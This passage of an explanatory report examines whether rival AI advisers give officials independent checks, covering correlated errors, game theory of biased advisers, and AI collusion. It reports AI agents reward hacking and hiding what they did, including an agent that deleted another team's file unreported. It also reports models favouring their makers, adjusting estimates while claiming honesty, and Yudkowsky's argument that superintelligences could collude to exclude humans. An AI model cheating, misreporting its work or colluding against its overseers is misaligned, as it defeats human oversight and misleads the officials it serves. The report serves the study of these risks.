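Much of the error was avoidable, though. The models' average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the combined forecast of Metaculus users, who could follow the news. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The effective-number formula doesn't account for this shared bias.

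If human forecasters pick up the models' errors, they too become less useful as a second opinion. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but no more than one would expect from people learning more about the likely outcomes. However, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 such questions. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, and probably less inclined than most people to trust a chatbot's answers.

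By December 2026, all three companies had released much stronger models than the ones in the study, and the newer models make fewer mistakes. If the trend on exam questions extends to forecasts, the remaining mistakes may be more alike than before, but Spiro's data can't show whether they are.

### Ten copies and ten different models

Two models from different companies could share many mistakes and still be better than two copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using a prediction market, in which traders buy shares in possible answers and the price reflects their combined opinion. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and each trial had 50 questions with two possible answers.

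The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy working alone. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

The traders could see the current price, which might have led them to copy one another. But the result was much the same when the researchers ran models separately, with no market. They used small models from four developers, and worked out what ten advisers would be worth at each level of correlation:

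| Ten advisers | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Copies of GLM-4 9B | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Copies of Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Switching to different models therefore helped, but ten of them were still worth little more than two independent advisers. Begin and colleagues nearly matched this with a single model by giving its copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. This reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy, and made ten copies worth about 2.1 independent advisers. Making the copies' answers more random also reduced the correlation, but adding enough randomness to beat a mixture of models lowered accuracy by about 9 points.

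The models were small, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Such questions may lead models to make the same mistakes more often than ordinary questions would. Even so, the correlation between different models was only 0.40, about half of what Spiro found for forecasts. Three advisers with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, compared with 1.2 at Spiro's figure. The studies differ in their models, questions and definitions of error, so officials can't assume that either number applies to the questions they ask.

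### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Whether two models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that researchers' choice of this baseline largely determines what they find. Garg had worked on the survey by Kim and colleagues, so the paper is partly a criticism of his own earlier results.

The baselines used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues did not account for some questions being harder than others. Jo and colleagues accounted for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses these to predict how often the model will be right. They applied it to each answer option separately, so it could also account for tempting wrong answers. When they reanalysed the two leaderboards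 this way, most of the excess agreement disappeared. For some pairs of models, a strong positive correlation became slightly negative.

The models may share more than a tendency to find the same questions hard, even though the results suggest little else. Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will classify the affected questions as hard, and the blind spot will disappear from the results. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. Their similarity showed up once the analysis included other companies' models.

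The same thing happened with 40 simple statistical models, all of one type, that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The models seemed unrelated until the researchers added models of other types. Jo and colleagues also prove that a complicated enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They say they can't tell whether the leaderboard models are independent or only look that way because they are so similar.

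Goel and colleagues also examined difficulty and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty did not explain why better models were more alike. But this conclusion is about the trend, which could be real even if the usual baselines exaggerate how similar models are overall.

An official deciding whether to trust two AIs that agree can mostly ignore this dispute, because advisers who find the same questions hard will fail together even if nothing else connects them, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. It matters more to an official looking for a better adviser. If the questions are hard for everyone, a human expert will probably get them wrong too. But if they are hard only for AI models trained in similar ways, a human expert could help far more than another company's AI.

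Other work suggests that the similarity is real but limited. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of each prompt. The models resembled one another, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the researchers reworded the prompt.

Kim and colleagues got a more worrying result when they simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had picked applicants at random. But the firms were all filling the same job, and some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable for it.

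### Finding models that fail separately

If a company's name is a poor guide to how its model's mistakes differ from others', a buyer needs another way to compare models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a method that doesn't require access to a model's inner workings. It uses a file compressor, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models write in similar patterns, compressing their answers together saves more space than compressing them separately.

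Researchers had 38 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and measured how similar every pair was. They allowed for savings that came only from how often each character appeared. They then gave the models ten tests and recorded how often each pair made the same mistake, after allowing for chance and ability.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer mistakes. The correlation was only −0.22, but it was negative on all ten tests. The fifth of pairs whose writing differed most still shared more mistakes than expected by chance, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning shared about as many mistakes as the rest.

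The method could help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but the correlation is too weak to show that a particular pair of models is independent. Tieman and Markou leave for later work the question of whether choosing dissimilar models makes a panel more accurate. Citing Kim and Goel, they call company labels weak proxies for independence, but they did not compare their own measure with the labels.

### Why separately built models err alike

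Spiro suspects that shared training data is one cause. All the large companies train their models on much of the public internet, so a misconception common online will reach every model. Spiro found some support for this in the forecasting data. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to err in the same subject areas as the models later did, which suggests the models had learned people's biases. The correlation was 0.87, but it came from only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in the questions resolved later.

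Models also don't reproduce the full range of opinion in their data. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that writes only positive reviews of books that readers disagreed about. This narrowing can be useful, as when a model writes code that is more efficient than most of what it learned from. But a minority view in the data may never appear in the advice, however many copies of the model an official consults.

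Training methods probably add to the similarity. After a model has learned from a large body of text, companies usually give it preference training. They show it pairs of answers with the better one marked, and adjust it to give more answers like the better ones. Begin and colleagues compared a public model, Tulu 3, before and after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one.

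This is good evidence about copies, because the researchers could compare the same model at successive stages. It is weaker evidence about rival companies' models, which would become more alike in this way only if the companies prefer similar answers. They may well, because they sell to similar customers, but Begin and colleagues did not test this. Goel and colleagues did find that the trend towards shared mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

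The models' basic design seems to matter less. Nearly all of them are transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 8 percentage points more often if they were built on the same specific design. But Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, a different type of network, and thought that changing the design might not be enough to make models differ.

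Models are also trained on one another's output. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one of the 38 models in Tieman and Markou's study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own model R1. Companies also use AI to label training material because human labelling is slow and expensive. A model trained this way may learn the other model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Officials who bought one AI from an American company and another from a Chinese one might wrongly assume that the two had nothing in common.

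### From test questions to policy advice

All of these measurements depend on questions with right answers. A question such as whether to impose a tariff has no answer key, so researchers can see whether models recommend the same thing but can't easily count their errors.

In April 2025, for example, when the US government announced tariffs on most of its trading partners, people asked several companies' chatbots for a simple way to set such tariffs. They reported that the chatbots proposed much the same formula, which divides the trade deficit with a country by the value of imports from it. An official who had tried three chatbots might have taken it for a standard method with wide support among economists.

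The reports are weak evidence of a shared mistake. They were informal trials, and asking for a simple formula to balance trade rules out most of what an economist would want to say. Human advisers given the same instruction might have produced the same calculation. The chatbots' agreement also doesn't show that anyone in government had used one. But officials do ask leading questions, and consulting three models won't challenge a question's assumptions if all three accept them.

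Forecasts are the closest thing to policy advice that researchers can score. Spiro's questions included some on geopolitics and economics, and advice on a blockade or a tariff depends on a forecast of how other countries will respond. Advice also depends on how much risk the adviser will accept, and models may differ more in that than in their forecasts. Suppose two models both wrongly predict that a rival government will back down, but only the one that accepts more risk recommends a blockade. The official gets two opposing recommendations and may feel well advised, although both depend on the same wrong prediction.

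### Differences in conduct

Models that share factual mistakes may still behave very differently. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

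Gray Swan tested 20 models. The rates below for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
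| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three Google models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict its conduct or its errors. An official would need results for the exact model in use, and new results after each update.

These rates limit how often two models can cheat on the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash can both cheat on at most 0.8 percent of tasks, because Astra cheats no more often than that. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash must both cheat on at least 13.7 percent of tasks, since their rates add up to 113.7 percent, and could both cheat on as many as 50.9 percent. A second adviser that rarely cheats could therefore be a useful check on one that often does, even if the two make many of the same factual mistakes.

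A model might cheat on a storage task without slanting its advice to a minister, but there is some reason to think the two behaviours are connected. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Differences in rates can also hide a widely shared tendency. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of its cybersecurity tests, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The models did not always admit it when the researchers asked. According to the news site CyberScoop, the institute found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and suspected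 that training techniques were responsible.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and all but one cheated. Strict instructions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a warning made the cheating worse.

A model that behaves well alone may also behave worse when working with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent cheated when the teammate's work was labeled as having passed. Most copied a cheat even when it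 was labeled as rejected.

The effect carried over to new problems. When agents that had seen a successful cheat moved on to a problem with no earlier submissions to look at, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Seeing another agent's work was enough to spread the cheating, without any agreement or shared goal. If rival companies' AIs worked from the same government files and read one another's reports, their conduct might become more alike than separate tests of each model would suggest.

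## Whether competition between advisers with different aims brings out the truth

A court expects the prosecutor and the defence lawyer to be one-sided, and relies on each to expose what the other leaves out. An official who consults AIs from rival companies might hope they will expose each other's omissions in the same way. The mathematics of shared error mostly concerns advisers who are trying to be right, so it doesn't settle whether this would work. Long before chatbots existed, economists began developing a different theory for advisers who know the answer and want to influence the decision.

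### A hawk and a dove

Suppose an official must decide how many interceptor missiles to buy. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. One adviser, a hawk, knows the right number but always wants the official to buy 12 more than that.

If the official believed every figure, the hawk would add 12 to it. If the official then subtracted 12, the hawk would add 24. So no exact figure is credible, but a vague answer can be. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which tests language models with a standard economic model of biased advice, gives the calculation. With a bias of this size, the hawk can credibly say only whether the right number is below or above 26, and the official buys about 13 or 63. If the right number is 26, the hawk would like 38, which is equally far from both purchases. Below 26 the hawk prefers 13, and above it 63, so the hawk has no reason to lie. The official's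 average squared error is about 360, compared with 850 without advice.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, modelled an official who consults two biased experts. Both experts know the truth, the second speaks after hearing the first, and the official knows how each is biased. If both are biased in the same direction, the official does no better with the pair than with the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both helps.

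To see why, add a dove, who also knows the right number but always wants 12 fewer. The official buys the hawk's number unless the dove proposes one at least 25 lower, and then the official buys the dove's. Suppose the right number is 50, so the dove wants 38. If the hawk says 50, the dove can accept it or cut it to 25 or less, and accepts because 50 is slightly closer to 38 than 25 is. If the hawk says 62, the dove can cut it to 37, which is almost ideal for the dove and much worse for the hawk than 50. The hawk therefore does best by telling the truth.

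This works whenever the right number is 25 or more. Below that, so large a cut is impossible, so the hawk reveals only that the number is low, and the official buys 12. The average squared error falls to about 13. Krishna and Morgan prove that two experts who speak in turn never reveal everything, so some vagueness is unavoidable here.

Suppose a second hawk, who wants 20 more than the right number, replaces the dove. If the right number is 50 and the first hawk says 62, the second has no reason to ask for a cut, because he would prefer 70. The official then hears two well-informed people accept a figure that is too high.

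Two hawkish advisers might still be useful if they reported separately, as Franklin Roosevelt's aides did. If the official always believed the lower of their two figures, neither adviser could gain by exaggerating alone. But both would gain if both exaggerated, so the method fails once each expects the other to exaggerate.

### The convex hull condition

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any number of AI advisers whose aims may differ in many ways. In the model, each company first fixes how its AI will respond in every possible conversation. The user learns these rules, decides how to question the AIs, and then acts. The companies care about what the user does, and none needs to share the user's aims.

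Their main condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's own. In symbols, for every action a and every state of the world y:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is how much the user values the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and U₁ to Uₖ are how much each of the k advisers values it. The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The constant c raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change which action looks best. The largest remaining gap is ε. The convex hull of the advisers' aims is the set of all mixes with such weights.

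The hawk and the dove meet this condition exactly, if each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the number of missiles the official buys and the number that adviser wants. When the official buys x more missiles than the right number, the hawk's loss is (x − 12)² and the dove's is (x + 12)². The average of the two is x² + 144, which is the official's own loss plus a constant. Two hawks who want 12 and 20 extra missiles can't meet the condition, because under any mix of their aims, the best number is still between 12 and 20 too high.

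Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company has an AI in the market, the favouritism cancels out and the average of the AIs' aims matches the doctor's.

Competition could then produce good advice. Suppose an official is getting results worth 60 out of 100, while a perfectly loyal AI would bring 90. Any company could switch to offering what the loyal AI would offer, and the official would get 90. If ε is zero, the weighted average of the companies' own scores must also rise by 30 points, so at least one company would gain by switching. An equilibrium is a situation in which no company can do better by changing only its own AI, so the original situation was not one. If ε is above zero, the average can be off by up to ε both before and after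 the switch, so a shortfall of up to 2ε can persist. The official never has to work out the weights, which are used only in the proof.

### What the user has to be able to do

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, each with different assumptions about the user. The first assumes that the user consults every AI, draws the right conclusions from everything they say, and picks the best action. It also assumes that a single loyal AI could have taught the user which action was best. Under these assumptions, the user does at most 2ε worse in every equilibrium than with that loyal AI.

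The second result allows for a less calculating user, who honestly reports in each round how good every option looks and then tends to choose better options, though not always the best. It also assumes that the user's knowledge and the AIs' knowledge overlap, so that having one makes the other less valuable. The user still comes close to the best possible outcome, but only after a very long conversation. By the theorem's formula, limiting the losses from imperfect choices and imperfect learning to a tenth of the scale each takes more than a trillion trillion rounds, even with two options. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

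In the third result, the user evaluates all the AIs, picks the best one and uses only that one. This needs no assumption about who knows what, and the shortfall is again at most 2ε. This is also closest to how governments buy things, because an agency might test several products and sign one contract. But the user has to judge correctly how good each AI's advice would be across all the questions that will come up.

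Opposite biases are not enough to bring out the truth if the advisers ignore each other. In an example by Collina and colleagues, two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts, the prosecutor wants convictions and the defence lawyer wants acquittals. Each lawyer also gains more when the verdict is correct, and the two lawyers' aims add up exactly to the judge's. Suppose each lawyer prepares as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows nothing more will convict. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent client and half the guilty ones. If the lawyer vouched for any more, the judge would no longer acquit on the lawyer's word. The judge gets two thirds of the verdicts right, no better than by convicting everyone. Companies would therefore have to design their AIs expecting officials to compare them.

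### Ethics, films and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of models comes closer to a person's views than the best single model. For ethical judgements, they had GPT-4.1 mini play an ordinary person and score 1,000 scenarios from 0 (wrong) to 100 (right). They then reworded the instructions in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect advisers. The best weighted mix had an average squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single adviser's.

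For films, the target was real viewers' average rating, and the best mix of advisers reduced the error by about 71 percent. A plain average of the 100 advisers did worse than the best single adviser, so the weights mattered. For opinion polls, the researchers compared nine language models' answers with people's answers to Pew Research surveys. On the four topic groups they present, the best mix consistently came closer to people's opinions than the best single model, and adding models generally helped.

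These results support the idea that a mix of advisers can be better than its members, but they are weaker evidence about rival companies. The ethical advisers were all one model following different instructions, and none had anything to sell. The experiments also measured average error, whereas ε is the largest error on any action in any situation. For example, a mix could match an official's views on a thousand ordinary questions and still be badly wrong about how much authority to give an AI.

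In separate simulations with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding a second adviser usually improved the result significantly. The games were small enough for a computer to find the equilibria by listing them, and the researchers knew the utilities in advance.

### With only one misaligned adviser

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much an official could learn from an adviser with no competitors. The official must answer several yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The adviser knows all the answers but wants the official to say yes as often as possible.

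Suppose an official must decide whether to fund each of several programmes, and each has a 40 percent chance of being worthwhile, independently of the rest. With no advice, the official rejects them all and is right 60 percent of the time. An adviser who wants as many funded as possible does best by recommending every worthwhile programme and two thirds of the others. A recommended programme then has an even chance of being worthwhile, which is just enough for the official to follow the recommendation. The official now funds 80 percent of the programmes and is still right 60 percent of the time.

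Yachbes and Tardos prove that the official never gains anything from such an adviser when the facts are independent. When the facts are connected, the official can gain, because advice that helps the adviser on one question may have to reveal something about another. Even then, the adviser closes at most half the gap between the official's score alone and a perfect score, so the official gets at most one and a half times as many answers right as they would alone. In their best example, with six questions, the official's average rises from 3.1 right answers to 3.9. Under Collina and colleagues' condition, with ε at zero, the official would get all six right if the competing advisers knew all the answers.

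### Two AIs that favour their makers

Suppose an official is choosing between logistics systems from companies A and B, and consults both companies' AIs. Each AI scores the options by how good they are for the government, but adds 30 points to its own maker's system. The official must also decide whether a person signs off on each shipment or the AI acts alone. Both AIs add 20 points to any option that lets the AI act alone.

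| Choice | Value to the government | A's AI | B's AI | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's system, with sign-off | 60 | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| B's system, with sign-off | 70 | 70 | 100 | 85 |
| A's system, AI acts alone | 45 | 95 | 65 | 80 |
| B's system, AI acts alone | 55 | 75 | 105 | 90 |

If sign-off were compulsory, only the first two rows would matter. A's AI rates the worse system higher, but an equal mix puts both systems 15 points above their real value. The biases cancel when the systems are compared, so competition between the advisers can identify the better one.

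They no longer cancel when all four choices are open. The equal mix ranks B's system acting alone first, although the government would lose 15 points by giving up sign-off. Changing the weights can't fix this, because both AIs value either system acting alone 5 points more than the same system with sign-off, and so does every mix. The smallest possible ε is 10 points, and a guarantee that allows a shortfall of 2ε, or 20 points, doesn't rule out the mistake.

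Adding more companies doesn't help if their AIs share the bias, but adding a sceptic would. Suppose a third adviser takes 40 points off any choice that lets an AI act alone. In an equal mix of the three, the biases about acting alone add up to 20 + 20 − 40, or zero, and every choice comes out 10 points above its real value. The sceptic makes the mix fair despite being more biased on the question than either AI. But the sceptic would have to know as much as the AIs, because the proof relies on any adviser being able to give the user the loyal AI's advice.

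The same problem can arise when rival advisers share a reason to oppose one of the options. If the government could also keep its existing staff and buy neither system, both companies' AIs would have a reason to argue against that option, and their rivalry over the contract would give neither a reason to argue for it. Officials considering rival vendors should therefore ask, for each decision that matters to them, whether any adviser has a reason to defend an option the others oppose.

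### Leanings of current models

Researchers have found some biases in AI agents that could cancel out and others that could not. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), AI agents chose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, preferred answers labelled with the name of an old Claude model to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of the two sets of questions. These opposing biases fit the pattern in the contracts example. But both agents also favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and comparing their choices would not remove that bias.

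On other questions, the favouritism was uneven. When a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against its maker, Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. An official with one unbiased adviser doesn't need another with an opposite bias, but would have to know which adviser was unbiased. That may also depend on the test. In the word-association tasks of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly linked good qualities with their own companies and chief executives rather than with competitors'.

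AI models from different companies seem to widely share a bias in favour of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models estimated salaries for about 2,000 real jobs, half in AI and half closely matched jobs outside it. On average they overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0 percent and the others by 3.5 percent. Changing only a non-AI job's title to that of its AI match raised the estimate by about 10 percent.

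All 11 models overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for the matched jobs, by between 4.6 and 18.9 percentage points. Any weighted average of their estimates would therefore have a bias of at least 4.6 points. An official who knew about the bias could subtract it from a salary estimate, but an adviser with a stake in the decision might respond by exaggerating more, as the hawk does. Overestimating AI salaries is also very different from wanting AI to have more authority. The study shows that rival companies' models can be biased in the same direction, but it doesn't show whether they are on the questions that would matter most to a government.

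Market pressure may also be weakest against shared dangers. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task. Diversion makes the remaining useful capacity more valuable, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that everyone bears, which weakens that deterrent because the loss would reduce production more than it would reduce the agents' reward. With plausible numbers, the model predicts little diversion for now. Pinter got those numbers by asking frontier AI models, which may not be neutral on the subject.

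### Advisers who can change their answers

Collina and colleagues assume that companies fix their AIs' behaviour before the official asks anything. This is partly realistic, since training a model is expensive and its weights don't change during a conversation. But a fixed model can still respond to the facts of each case, and the company can replace it or change its instructions. *Truthful AI Advisors* points out that AI advisers usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. So the hawk's situation may be the better model. The choice of model matters even when the advisers' biases cancel out, because the hawk and the dove would reveal everything under Collina and colleagues' assumptions but not under Krishna and Morgan's.

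Collina and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect models without commitment to become more relevant as AI agents remember more and adapt over time. An official could get some of the benefit of commitment by keeping one version of an AI model and testing it repeatedly, but would miss out on improvements in later versions.

### Knowing what each adviser wants

The rule for the hawk and the dove depends on the official knowing both biases. Suppose the official thinks the dove wants 12 fewer missiles than the country needs, but the dove really wants 20 fewer. The country needs 50, and the hawk says so. The dove would like 30 and can get close to that by cutting the figure to 25. The official thinks the dove would ask for so large a cut only if the hawk had exaggerated, and so buys 25, half of what the country needs.

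The user in Collina and colleagues' analysis doesn't have to know the advisers' aims, but does have to know how each AI would respond in any situation, which is at least as demanding. Current models give users little help with this. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid offer from another company and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50 percent of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper that supports moving, compared with 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 percent of its answers about an Anthropic offer. The other models the researchers tested almost never mentioned one.

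A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and added that the answer would decide whether money went to a good cause or a bad one. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for that outcome. Claude models often repeated that they were giving an honest estimate while adjusting the figures until the total favoured the good cause.

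### Enough variety

AIs might differ in their aims by accident. If every company tries to build an AI that shares the official's aims and errs at random, the errors average out as the number of companies grows. Collina and colleagues' formula implies that, for a decision with ten options and ten possible situations, 415 such AIs are enough to bring their average within 0.1 of the official's own valuation of every option in every situation, with 95 percent confidence. Fewer might be enough. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but companies that use similar data and training methods may well err in the same direction, as they do on factual questions. Averaging even 415 AIs would not remove an error they all share.

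The theory also doesn't cover honest mistakes that all the AI advisers make. It assumes that they have the same information and use it correctly, so competition can at best bring out what they know.

### Many officials at once

A government has many officials, who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and shows that competition still protects every user, under a version of the mixing condition, if an AI can treat each user differently. If each company must offer everyone the same AI, there are equilibria in which the AIs reveal essentially nothing useful. A company may withhold a fact from everyone because it dislikes what one user would do with it.

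In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, committee members read one another's conversations with the AI. An adviser who has to give everyone the same answer may prefer to say less, which complicates the case for letting officials do this.

The protection for separate users also requires that a company's interest in what they all do is roughly the sum of its interests in what each one does. This assumption is reasonable for a company that sells software to several departments. It fails if the company gains only when the Pentagon and Congress both agree to something. It also fails for Agent-5 in the race ending, because Agent-5's plans depend on many officials going along with it.

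### Rivals who don't cooperate, and users who can judge

In an equilibrium, no company gains by changing its own AI while the others stay as they are. Companies might still gain by changing their AIs together, so the guarantees don't cover advisers who collude. Even a hawk and a dove could make a deal if they were advising on a second decision too, with both supporting more missiles now and a treaty later.

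Competition also rewards the AI that officials think is best, which may not be the one that serves them best, especially when the harm from bad advice takes years to appear. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that, in experiments, training models to win customers, voters or social media audiences can itself make them misaligned. Experiments on debate between AIs are one way to find out how well people can judge opposing arguments.

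Some biases can't be seen in a single answer. Betley and colleagues found a bias in Claude Fable 5's lists of research papers by asking the same question many times with the companies' names changed and comparing the answers. Each list might have looked reasonable to the person who asked for it.

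## Whether rival AI advisers would cooperate against the people they advise

Rival AI advisers protect an official only as long as neither can do better by siding with the other. The theory of competing advisers assumes that they make no deals. If they do, its guarantees no longer hold, even when a mix of their aims would suit the official perfectly. Researchers have argued for years about whether highly capable AIs would collude against the people they advise. Current AI agents favour some companies' models over others when they judge answers, but that is very different from two advisers agreeing to deceive a minister.

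### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that several superintelligent AIs would be no safer than one. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, once asked him why a balance of power among different AIs couldn't keep the law enforced. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences able to make binding agreements would "form a natural coalition that excludes mammals", so their balance of power would not include people.

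His argument starts with what each AI stands to gain. Suppose two misaligned AIs advise the same government, and each values complete control of the future at 100 and being shut down at 0. If either exposes the other, officials lose faith in both and shut both down. If both keep quiet, they eventually take over and toss a coin for control. An AI that doesn't care what its rival would do with the world values the rival's victory at 0, so the coin toss is worth 50 to it. Even an AI that values the rival's victory at −50 gets 25 from the toss, which is better than being shut down. Only an AI that values the rival's victory at −100 or lower has nothing to gain from keeping quiet.

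So the two AIs don't need to have the same aims to cooperate. Yudkowsky accepts that one might betray the other if their aims were exact opposites, but he thinks building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's aims than current training methods provide.

Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to be better than people at making deals they can trust each other to keep, because they could work out how other AIs are likely to reason. Each would consider the range of AIs it might be dealing with, estimate how far they would cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate was high enough. Two AIs might also build a third that they both trusted to enforce the deal.

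People can't join this bargain, because they can't predict a much more intelligent AI well enough to know whether it will keep its word. Yudkowsky considers it effectively impossible for them to verify that a superintelligence would keep a promise once they could no longer threaten it. He adds that officials who understood AIs well enough to join wouldn't need several, because they could negotiate with one AI or build one that they knew would cooperate with them.

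D'Angelo replied that one could argue something similar about lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers often know one another better than they know their clients, and they strike bargains all the time, yet trials still bring out much of the truth. But a judge understands the law as well as they do and can punish a lawyer who cheats. Nineteenth-century European powers are a less comforting precedent. They had fought one another for centuries, yet divided up most of Africa with little fighting among themselves and without asking the people who lived there.

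### Drexler's reply

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish superintelligent AIs. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, first published the argument in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

His main claim is that collusion becomes harder as the AIs grow more numerous and differ more in their knowledge, jobs and incentives. If one AI proposes a plan and several others are assigned to find faults in it, a single honest critic may be enough to spoil a plot.

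A plot among AIs could be harder to keep secret the more AIs it involves. Suppose each AI has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot between two AIs would then stay secret 90 percent of the time, a plot among 20 would stay secret 36 percent of the time, and a plot among 50 only 8 percent. But AIs that reason alike would not decide independently. If all 50 always made the same choice, the plot would stay secret 95 percent of the time, as if there were only one AI. For this reason, Drexler accepts that designers must sometimes treat several copies of a model as a single source.

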